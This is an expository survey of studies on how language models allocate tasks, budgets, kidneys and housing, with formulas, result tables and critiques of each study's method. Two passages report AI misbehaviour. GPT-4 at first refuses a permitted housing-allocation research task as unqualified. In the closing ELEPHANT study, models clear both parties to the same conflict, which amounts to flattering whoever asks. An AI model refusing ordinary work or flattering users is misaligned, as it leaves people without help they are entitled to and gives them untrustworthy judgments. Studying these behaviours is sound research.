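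The strict answers could do more harm when an assistant only gives advice. A user who asks whether an inheritance offer is acceptable may hear "no" and reject it, without learning that the model applied a cutoff at exactly one quarter. Han and colleagues recommend that designers have the model report its criterion along with its recommendation. The user could then see that the offer was $1.25 short and decide whether that was worth an argument.

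## Allocating work and budgets over many decisions

If Ana is slightly better than Ben at every task, giving each new task to Ana can seem sensible and still leave Ben with no work. A test with only one decision can't show this. Cookson and colleagues found that in one-off problems, models told to be fair mostly favoured total welfare over equality. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, which researchers at Tencent and two universities released in October 2025, tests what models do over a long series of decisions when they can see how unequal the result has become.

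### About a hundred assignments

The prompt makes the model the mayor of a small town, who must assign each task to one of twelve members. Whoever gets the task earns a commission, even if the answer is wrong. The members are smaller open language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with names such as AAA and KKK. The tasks are maths problems and factual questions that require combining several sources.

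There are 63 cases of 50 tasks each. The researchers grouped tasks that the same members tend to get right, so the stronger members stay stronger throughout a case. If a member fails, the mayor can give the task to somebody else, so a typical case takes about 100 rounds. After each round, the model receives the result, every member's record so far, and running measures of efficiency and inequality. Otherwise it has access to only the last three turns, so it depends heavily on those records and measures.

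The measure of inequality is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. If $n$ members have received $x_1, \dots, x_n$ tasks, with an average of $\bar{x}$, then

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{k} |x_j - x_k|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose four members have received 1, 1, 2 and 6 tasks. The differences between the six pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 32. The average is 2.5 tasks, so the denominator is $2 \times 4^2 \times 2.5 = 80$ and the Gini coefficient is 0.4. With twelve members, a coefficient of 0.5 could mean that six of them share all the work equally and the other six get none.

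Efficiency is the return on investment, the total reward for correct answers divided by the total cost. A member's cost is the length of its answer divided by its speed, so it roughly measures computing time. The overall score multiplies equality by efficiency:

$$\text{Score} = (1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{return on investment}$$

A Gini coefficient of 0.4 and a return of 50 would give a score of 30.

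### Unequal but not very efficient

The researchers tested 20 models released between March and September 2025, along with some simple rules. The table shows a selection, ordered by score.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the members with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
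| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Only five models beat random assignment: the three above it in the table, plus DeepSeek V3.1 and Hunyuan-TurboS. The first two rules beat all 20 models. Every model divided the work much less equally than random assignment did, and *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* interprets this as a strong utilitarian preference in most of them.

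The returns don't fit that interpretation well. An allocator that optimised only for efficiency should come close to the return of 122 that a simple rule achieved, but the best model, Hunyuan-TurboS, reached 69. GPT-5 divided the work far less equally than the rule that favours whoever has the fewest tasks, but its return was only five points higher. Grok 4's return was barely higher than that of random assignment.

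Part of the explanation is that some models relied on the members' reputations. At the start, the mayor sees each member's scores on standard AI tests. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each member correlated at 0.88 with these scores, but at only 0.26 with the members' actual returns. For GPT-4.1, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.79. According to the prompt, the starting profile includes costs, but the printed version lists only test scores. Larger models often cost more to run, so a mayor who chose the most accurate members could solve many tasks and still get a poor return.

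General ability didn't predict the models' scores as mayors. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, but they came 13th and 19th as mayors. DeepSeek V3 was 25th on Arena and first as mayor. The five best mayors averaged 1403 on Arena, compared with 1434 for the five worst.

Many scores are close, so the exact order matters less. In an appendix table, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 30.22 with the same unmodified prompt, which would move it from fifth place to first.

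### Shorter answers, threats and promises

The researchers also asked nine of the models to explain their choices briefly or in a single short sentence. With the one-sentence limit, the Gini coefficient rose for eight of the nine. DeepSeek V3's rose from 0.41 to 0.58 as its average output fell from 358 to 45 tokens (words or word fragments).

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* concludes that models become more utilitarian when they reason less. But the return rose for only five of the nine models, and for two of those it barely changed. Hunyuan-TurboS's allocations became much less equal and less efficient, with its return falling from 69 to 47. Shorter reasoning may have led models to choose the same few members repeatedly. The allocations made by OpenAI's o3 also became less equal and less efficient, although its outputs didn't get shorter, so some of these changes must have another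 cause.

Social pressure had the opposite effect on equality. The researchers added one of four messages to the prompts of the five best and five worst models. The messages threatened the mayor with dismissal for being unfair, promised a stronger position for being fair, appealed to justice, or appealed to the team's shared values.

| Added message | Average change in 1 − Gini | Average change in return |
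|---|---|---|
| Promise | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Threat | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Appeals to justice or shared values | +0.02 to +0.03 | −1.03 to −2.69 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat. Its equality measure rose by more than 0.2, and its return fell by about 18 points.

The researchers attribute the larger effects to the incentives, but both the threat and the promise begin by telling the mayor that it must be fair, while the two appeals do not. That order alone might have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't test this. The conference version of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, describes the models' behaviour as easily perturbed by persuasion. That description seems too strong when a model divides the work more equally after being told to be fairer.

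### Whether a task is a benefit

The benchmark assumes that each task benefits whoever gets it, which is odd when the recipients are language models, since they have no use for a commission. The prompt calls them members of a town, but it also describes them by their scores on AI tests and explains that one test measures "the model's ability" to follow instructions. A mayor could easily conclude that it is choosing between software tools, in which case using the best one more often harms nobody.

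The prompt also affects how much inequality to expect. It instructs the mayor to assign work "fairly and efficiently", so the benchmark doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions efficiency. In the worked example, Mark fails a task, John Doe completes it, and the mayor then gives John Doe the next task. A model that copies this pattern will concentrate the work on members who succeed. In ordinary use, too, people who ask for a task to be assigned usually want somebody who can do it.

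In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States and 21 newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.20, to act as a manager assigning projects to either a human or an AI worker. For each project, the manager saw how much more or less accurate the human would be than the AI, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual work.

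When the prompt didn't mention how important the project was, people needed about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. They would accept a human who was 10 points less accurate if the human would enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work. People gave enjoyment more weight when the project would be unpleasant for the human. Most models also gave enjoyment some weight, but for 13 of the 21 models, that weight differed significantly from people's.

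The importance of the project affected models' choices much more than people's. The enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy rose from low-stakes to high-stakes projects by 3.2 points for people and by a median of 18.1 points for the models. In high-stakes projects, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

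For most of these models, then, a task can be a burden as well as a benefit. But each decision was independent and involved a different imaginary worker, so the study can't show whether models share enjoyable or unpleasant work evenly among the same people over time.

### How the score sets the trade-off

Even if every task were a benefit, the score would still reflect one particular view of how much equality is worth, because doubling equality raises the score as much as doubling the return. Other weights would change the results considerably. Under the current formula, only five of the 20 models beat random assignment. With the average figures from the leaderboard, none would beat it if the equality term were squared, and 18 would if the formula used the term's square root.

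An alternative is to estimate each model's own trade-off. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, do this with comparison questions and a family of averages called power means:

$$M_p(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s welfare. When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes of the same group by total welfare. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to people who are worse off. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts, as in Rawlsian maximin. Becquey and colleagues needed few questions to estimate a model's trade-off, and found that trade-offs differ between models.

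### Choosing public projects

In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on how their city spends part of its budget. This also involves many linked choices, because funding one project leaves less for the others. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) had three open models choose the projects: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of it that Nvidia had trained further, and Qwen 2.5 72B.

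The study used 24 sets of votes from an experiment with online workers. Each set has about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of 400,000 or 500,000 dollars. In one set, the projects include laptops for a learning centre, which cost 27,000 dollars, and a dog park, which costs 250,000. The models had to maximise total utility, meaning voters' approval of the funded projects, without exceeding the budget. The study therefore tests whether models can carry out a given aim and provides little evidence about what they consider fair. A choice with high total approval can still leave some voters with none of the projects they wanted.

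Damle and Faltings compared the models with a simple algorithm that ranks projects by approval per dollar and funds each one that still fits the budget. The models saw one of three inputs: the actual votes, only the voters' age, sex and education, or ballots that GPT-4o had rewritten in ordinary language. The table averages the results over the three models and three styles of prompt.

| Information about voters | Utility, relative to the algorithm | Answers in the right format and within budget |
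|---|---|---|
| Votes | 67% | 80% |
| Age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |
| Ballots in ordinary language | 70% | 75% |

Prompt style mattered more than the type of information. When given the actual votes, Qwen reached 59% of the algorithm's utility if told to follow the algorithm step by step, but 90% if told to treat the task as an optimisation problem, although both prompts required the same approval-to-cost ratios. In one case, Llama stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, while the algorithm spent $481,400.

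Damle and Faltings suggest that the models inferred what voters wanted from their personal details, but the models also saw the projects' descriptions and costs. In some of the printed examples, costs varied far more than popularity, so a model could do fairly well just by choosing cheap projects. A useful baseline would be to pick the cheapest projects until the money ran out.

The models' predictions of which projects would be popular are also weak evidence. Depending on the model and prompt, they identified between 49% and 73% of the most popular three quarters of the projects. Random guessing would average about 75% if the measure is the share of those projects that the model also placed in its top three quarters. The models did better on the most popular quarter, identifying 31% to 47% of those projects, compared with about 25% for guessing. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory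 Budgeting* (2025) similarly suggests that demographic details predict a project's success less well than its description and past votes.

Other researchers leave the final choice to a fixed rule. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, had a language model write the rule. The resulting rules achieved higher total utility than existing ones that were similarly fair. A city could inspect and test such a rule before using it. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) used more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how absent voters would have voted. Errors in these estimates affected the outcome less under voting methods designed for fair representation than under majority voting.

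### Recipients who respond

Nobody seems to have published a long-running test in which a language model divides work or money among real people. This matters because people react to how they are treated. Someone who never gets a task may lose skills or leave, while someone who gets every task may improve or burn out. None of this can happen in the mayor's town, because the researchers computed every member's answer to every task in advance.

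Experiments with other kinds of AI show how such a test could work. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a system that learned by trial and error to redistribute money among players over repeated rounds. It was trained to win the votes of simulated players who imitated real ones. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on new people.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), 640 people played in groups of four for 40 rounds. An allocator gave each player resources from a shared pool, and the players decided how much to return. If they returned too little, the pool ran out and the game ended. The players' bonuses depended on what they kept, so both the allocator's choices and their own affected their pay. Putting a language model in the allocator's place would show whether it keeps favouring the most productive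 people when the others can respond.

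## Choosing who gets a kidney, housing or urgent care

Fair-division experiments specify how much each good is worth to each person. Decisions about kidneys, housing and urgent care come with no such numbers, so the allocator has to decide which facts about people's lives matter and how much.

### Fourteen pairs of patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models 14 choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Each choice is between two patients who need the same kidney, described by their age (18, 32, 55 or 90), alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (none, one or two), and number of dependent children (none, one or two). According to the prompt, whoever misses out stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. The patients differ in only one respect in nine of the choices, and in at least two in the other five.

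The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each completed the whole series 60 times at a temperature of 1, in the same order as the human participants and with its earlier answers still in its context.

When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The appendix table for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the reverse in three of these cases, which doesn't match the paper's text, so the table's rows may be in the wrong order. The models split over dependents. The table shows how often eight of them chose the patient with two dependents.

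| Model | Two dependents against none, otherwise alike | Two against one, otherwise alike | Age 32 with two, against age 18 with none | Two and two drinks a day, against one and one drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | 8% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 52% | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
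| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% | 35% | 80% |

Most of the models favoured the parent of two when nothing else differed, as people did. When age or drinking also differed, the models no longer agreed with one another, and several chose differently from most people.

Dickerson and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as preferring patients with fewer dependents. A simpler explanation is that it ignored dependents and picked whichever patient was described first. In every case where only dependents differed, the first patient had fewer of them. When the researchers swapped the order of the patients, Claude changed its usual choice in five of the 14 cases, all involving different numbers of dependents. It also changed its choice in five cases when it could not see its earlier answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its choice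 in six cases when the questions came in a different order. DeepSeek-R1 changed its choice in at most one case under any of these variations.

Changing the temperature had little effect on the models' choices. The paper reports that nearly every model reversed its choice in the same two cases at both higher and lower temperatures, but the rows for those cases appear to be swapped in the tables for those runs. Switching them back removes most of the change.

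### One answer nearly every time

Across the 14 cases, 17.3% of the human answers went against the majority. The models departed from their own usual answers much less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. DeepSeek V3, Gemma and Gemini 2.0 Flash were at 2% or less, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were between 3% and 4.4%. Each model's rate is measured against its own usual answers, so a model could score close to zero while disagreeing with most people.

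Some of this consistency is desirable, because two patients with the same needs should get the same answer. But if many people made these choices, about one in six decisions would favor the other patient, so someone who lost under one person's priorities might be chosen under another's. When one model makes all the decisions, the same kind of patient loses every time. Dickerson and colleagues also worry that a single firm recommendation hides reasonable disagreement from readers. They suggest showing several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. Sampling one model repeatedly wouldn't supply those frequencies, because its answers vary so little.

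The models also combined considerations more rigidly than people did. In a second experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people had already judged. People mostly put age before drinking, but they might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Regardless of the other facts, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker.

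However, those priorities sometimes depended on whether a model could see its earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see them, and put age strictly first when they couldn't.

A third set of cases added facts such as criminal record, time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. When one patient compared favourably on every count, typically over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In the cases designed to divide people, most models often sided with the minority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. Models were also less willing than people to let having children or drinking less make up for a patient's serious crimes.

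### Offering a coin toss

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 cases with a third option, "Flip a coin", because a model that has to name one patient can't express doubt. People used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. They then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording made some difference to the answers from Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision stayed rare overall.

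Raising the temperature to 2 made GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 choose the coin flip almost every time. But much of their text at that setting was gibberish, so the result is poor evidence of moral hesitation.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a newer study by Hosseini and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. It tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. People and models could choose between two patients at random, treat the one with no harmful habits, or treat the one who had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. Most people chose the patient with no harmful habits, while the models mostly chose to decide at random.

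Both the models and people held patients highly responsible for the habit itself, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Extended reasoning made most models attribute more responsibility, which brought them closer to people, but if anything it pushed their decisions further towards chance. The models were more lenient than people when the patient hadn't known about the health risks.

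Drinking therefore decided the outcome in one kidney study and was mostly set aside in the other. The studies used different models and also described drinking differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* lists drinks per day as a number next to age, and a model could treat it as a sign of how well the transplant will work. The vignettes in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* state that one patient receives the treatment because of the other's behaviour, which makes blame the explicit reason. Asking each question separately, without the earlier answers, gave much the same results, so the preceding questions about responsibility probably weren't the cause.

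Models may also choose a coin flip because one kidney can't be shared equally, and an equal chance of getting it is the closest alternative. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* found that models tend to interpret justice as equal distribution. But if that were the whole explanation, the models in the earlier study should have flipped the coin too. Giving both descriptions to the same models would show how much their choices depend on the wording.

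### Training on human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller models, which means they trained them further on a limited set of examples. The data came from 132 people who each made 40 kidney decisions about randomly generated patients. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and then tested them on predicting the last ten.

| Model | Two options, before | After | With a coin flip, before | After |
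|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

The untrained models did little better than guessing when choosing between two patients. After training, they chose lighter drinkers more often and patients with fewer dependents less often, which brought them closer to the human pattern. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, did about as well as a decision tree, a simple program that checks a short series of facts about each patient. The tree, trained on the same decisions, reached 78% accuracy with two options and 64% with the coin.

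Training also taught the models to flip the coin, but not when to flip it. In more than 60% of the cases where they flipped, the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given information about the patients but not about who was deciding, and people don't all flip the coin for the same pairs.

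The researchers showed eight larger models 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20, to see whether the examples would help. Accuracy hardly improved on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, but GPT-4o's fell from 61% to 57%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 examples reached 77%, so the examples contained enough information for better predictions. Simply showing a general-purpose model someone's past choices seems a poor way to make it decide as that person would.

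### Ranking a real waiting list

Transplant centres have far more than three facts about each patient. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records from the US transplant network to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They first asked the models whether particular kidneys and patients were compatible. Compatibility depended on blood type, height and weight. The models were right in 69% to 78% of trials when they weren't told these criteria, and in 80% to 88% when they were.

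Then the models chose one patient, or ranked all 15, for each of 20 kidneys. All the patients were compatible, so the models had to use other criteria. They often cited time on the waiting list and distance from the donor. Claude and Gemini were more consistent across runs than GPT-4o.

These considerations can conflict, as they did for one kidney from a donor with blood type A. All three models ranked two patients from nearby states highest and the only two patients with type AB lowest. Type AB patients can accept a kidney of any blood type, so the models may have ranked them low to leave this one for people with fewer options. But one of the AB patients had waited 682 days, among the three longest waits, and that patient's rank varied more between runs. Murray and colleagues think the models gave more weight to the long wait in some trials and to blood type in others. Inconsistency of this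 kind probably reflects an unresolved conflict between principles, not just random noise.

### Who needs housing most, or who will do best with it

Services for homeless people face a similar conflict. *Vulnerability-first* allocation, the usual policy in US homelessness services, gives the scarcest help to the people at greatest risk. *Outcome-first* allocation gives it to the people likely to do best with it. Medical triage often similarly favours those expected to improve most.

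In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested which priority language models follow when they allocate housing. They used ten pairs of households from a 2022 study by Amanda Kube and colleagues, who had drawn the pairs from St. Louis records and shown them to 458 online workers. One household in each pair gets transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with support, and the other gets emergency shelter. Some versions include a prediction of whether each household will need help again within two years.

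The researchers count a choice as outcome-oriented if it favours the household at lower risk, even if the other household would benefit more. Suppose Ana's household has a 60% risk of returning to homelessness after a shelter and 40% after transitional housing, while Ben's has risks of 20% and 15%. Giving the housing to Ben would count as outcome-oriented. But the housing would lower Ana's risk by 20 percentage points and Ben's by only five, so an allocator who wanted to prevent as much homelessness as possible would choose Ana, as would one who put the most vulnerable first.

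The study tested eight models: Llama 3.3 70B, a 70B Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model judged every pair ten times under each of four conditions. With only the households' details, each model usually gave the same answer when a pair was repeated, but its priorities changed from pair to pair, much as the online workers' had. With only the predictions, each model followed one priority consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the higher-risk household 94% of the time, and the other seven leaned towards the lower-risk one.

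When given both kinds of information, most models moved towards the priority they had shown with predictions alone, and people had reacted similarly. Asking the models to make their own prediction first had little effect, though the same step had shifted about a third of people towards prioritising outcomes. A city that gave these models a risk score to find the most vulnerable households could therefore get the opposite result. The prompt mentioned household need but didn't tell the models which priority to follow, so the study can't show whether an explicit instruction would have prevented this.

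GPT-4 at first refused to decide, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified. The researchers asked again until every model gave a usable answer, so their results leave out refusals, which might have been the clearest sign of indecision.

### Rankings from intake records

For their second task, Pokharel and colleagues used confidential questionnaires from households that sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the data private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, on their own computers. The models compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households. An algorithm called rank centrality then turned the results into a full ranking, giving a household more credit for beating others that rank highly. The researchers repeated the whole process once for each model.

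They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The official score in the table comes from the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used.

| Households | Llama, run to run | DeepSeek, run to run | Llama's two runs against the official score | DeepSeek's two runs against the official score |
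|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Neither model reproduced its own ranking well. Llama tended to rank households with high vulnerability scores slightly lower, while DeepSeek tended to rank them slightly higher. Correlations with a second official score, for medical frailty, were between −0.03 and 0.16. The questions that best predicted a household's rank changed between runs and often included ones the household had left blank.

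*Street-Level AI* treats the weak correlations as a failure to recognise vulnerability. But the prompt asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing, not which was more vulnerable. A model that favoured households likely to succeed would produce a negative correlation like Llama's even if it judged vulnerability well.

The researchers also checked whether the rankings predicted which households caseworkers had placed in intensive programmes. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a household placed in such a programme ranks above one that wasn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek 0.52 and 0.51. The uncertainty ranges for the VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap considerably, so the VI-SPDAT's lead is tentative. For families and young people, every ranking,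 including the official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

### Contradictions within a ranking

A ranking can also be unreliable because the comparisons behind it contradict one another. If a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Cara and Cara ahead of Ana, no ranking can match all three judgments. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) count these *circular triads* to measure how consistent a model's comparisons are.

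Suppose a model compares every pair among $n$ households and household $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons. In any three households without a contradiction, exactly one beats the other two. Counting the pairs of households that each one beats therefore gives the number of consistent triples, and the remainder are circular:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The *coefficient of consistency* compares this number with the largest one possible:

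$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

It is 1 if there are no contradictions and 0 if there are as many as possible.

In an example with five households, A to E, A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. They have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Of the ten possible triples, $6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8$ are consistent, and the other two (B, C, E and B, D, E) are circular triads. Five households can produce at most five circular triads, so the coefficient is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. Both contradictions come from E's win over B, and reversing that judgment would raise the coefficient to 1. A ranks first either way, but under the original judgments B and C are tied on wins, so second place depends on how the ranking method breaks the tie.

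For large groups, about $(1-\zeta)/4$ of triples are circular. If a model decided every comparison by coin toss, about a quarter of triples would be circular and $\zeta$ would be close to zero.

### Consistent within a run, stable between runs

A model can avoid contradictions and still be unreliable. If it used an unrelated order each day and applied it consistently, its coefficient would be 1 every day. A model that repeated the same contradictory judgments every day would have a low coefficient but produce the same ranking each time.

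The 2026 study measured both properties in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8B Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. It used the St. Louis records and 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Stability is measured by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.9 means the two rankings agree on 95% of pairs. Each cell shows consistency within a run, then stability between runs.

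| Data | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.93, 0.90 | between the other two, highest |
| Families | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.82, 0.90 |

Llama's choices were the most consistent in all four groups. Qwen's were the most stable in all four but the least consistent in three. Among the families, about 5% of Qwen's triples were circular (A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with about 3% of Llama's. Qwen's lead in stability was only 0.001 to 0.002 among the young people and emergency patients, which is too small to guide a choice between models.

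Adding comparisons also affects the two measures differently. When Pokharel and colleagues simulated 30 candidates with a coefficient of about 0.86, two rankings based on different random fifths of the comparisons had a $\tau$ of about 0.55. Agreement rose steadily as the rankings used more of the same comparisons, while the estimated coefficient did not change. The researchers therefore recommend first comparing every pair in a small group, such as 30 people. More comparisons won't remove the contradictions if the coefficient is low, but they should help if it is high and the rankings still vary.

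Both measures can give a bad rule a perfect score. A model that ranked patients alphabetically would get one, and a model with a consistent bias against some group could too. The formula also treats every comparison as having a winner, although the prompts let the models declare a tie. Sometimes a model named one household as its choice but argued for the other, and a second model had to work out which one it had chosen.

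Llama 3 8B was much more consistent in the 2026 St. Louis study than in the 2025 one. Its rankings correlated at no more than 0.25 between runs in 2025, but reached a $\tau$ of 0.88 to 0.92 in 2026. The two statistics aren't interchangeable, but that can't account for such a large gap. The 2026 prompt, which the researchers had revised repeatedly to improve consistency, defined vulnerability, asked which household was more vulnerable and required a short explanation. They also set the temperature to 0.1. The earlier instability was therefore at least partly a product of the set-up.

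### Whose judgment to match

Judging whether a model's stable rankings are right requires a standard to compare them with. The available human standards disagree, so a model that closely matched one would have to depart from another. The online workers in Kube's study were split between prioritising vulnerability and prioritising outcomes. The VI-SPDAT prioritises vulnerability, but its scores barely predicted which families and young people caseworkers placed in intensive programmes.

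Comparing a model's priorities with those of lay people can help show whether the public would find them strange. But agreement with lay people is a weak basis for deciding who gets housing, because the online workers had no experience of the services and weren't affected by the results. In the kidney studies, matching the majority would sometimes mean giving a patient lower priority for past drinking, and people disagree about whether that is fair.

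The official score has the advantage of being adopted through a public process, but its quality is doubtful. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how Los Angeles once used the VI-SPDAT to rank people for supportive housing. Its creators had repeatedly said they didn't design it to match people to housing, and the city found evidence that it was racially biased and measured vulnerability poorly. Los Angeles now uses a revised version, and only to help decide who is eligible. A low correlation with the original score could mean that a model is worse at judging vulnerability, or that it has avoided some of the score's mistakes.

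Caseworkers know things that aren't in the questionnaire, but their decisions also depend on which homes are available that week. Some flats are only for veterans or for people with HIV. A household that got nothing may have ranked high on need but had no suitable vacancy, so even someone who judged need perfectly would predict some placements wrongly.

A better test would first fix the rule and then check whether the model applies it. The emergency-room data would allow this, since the prompt explains the hospital's five urgency levels and the records contain the level a nurse assigned, but *Can LLMs Rank?* reports only consistency. For housing, the newer prompt defines vulnerability as the chance of needing help again within two years. Researchers could compare the model's judgments with what happened to each household, after allowing for the help it received.

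Choosing the rule is harder. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape housing policy in Los Angeles. The interviewees were open to using an AI matching tool alongside staff, but had no consensus on its design. The researchers showed them one version that gave supportive housing to different groups at equal rates and another that aimed for equal rates of leaving homelessness between groups. A single policy can rarely achieve both, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more before anyone can judge whether a model's ranking is right.

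## Changing who asks and who the claimants are

Two people who disagree about whether need, effort or place in a queue should decide who gets something can still agree that a model's answer shouldn't depend on which of them asked. Researchers can test whether it does without first choosing a fairness rule. They keep the claims the same, change only who asks or who the claimants are, and check whether the answer changes.

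### The same conflict told by each side

In the largest tests, each party to a conflict asks separately. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had cleared the poster in every case. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's point of view. The researchers showed 11 models the two versions separately and counted how often a model cleared both narrators.

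On average, the models cleared both in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), 65% for DeepSeek V3 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. The posts cover interpersonal conflicts in general, not just disputes over money or property.

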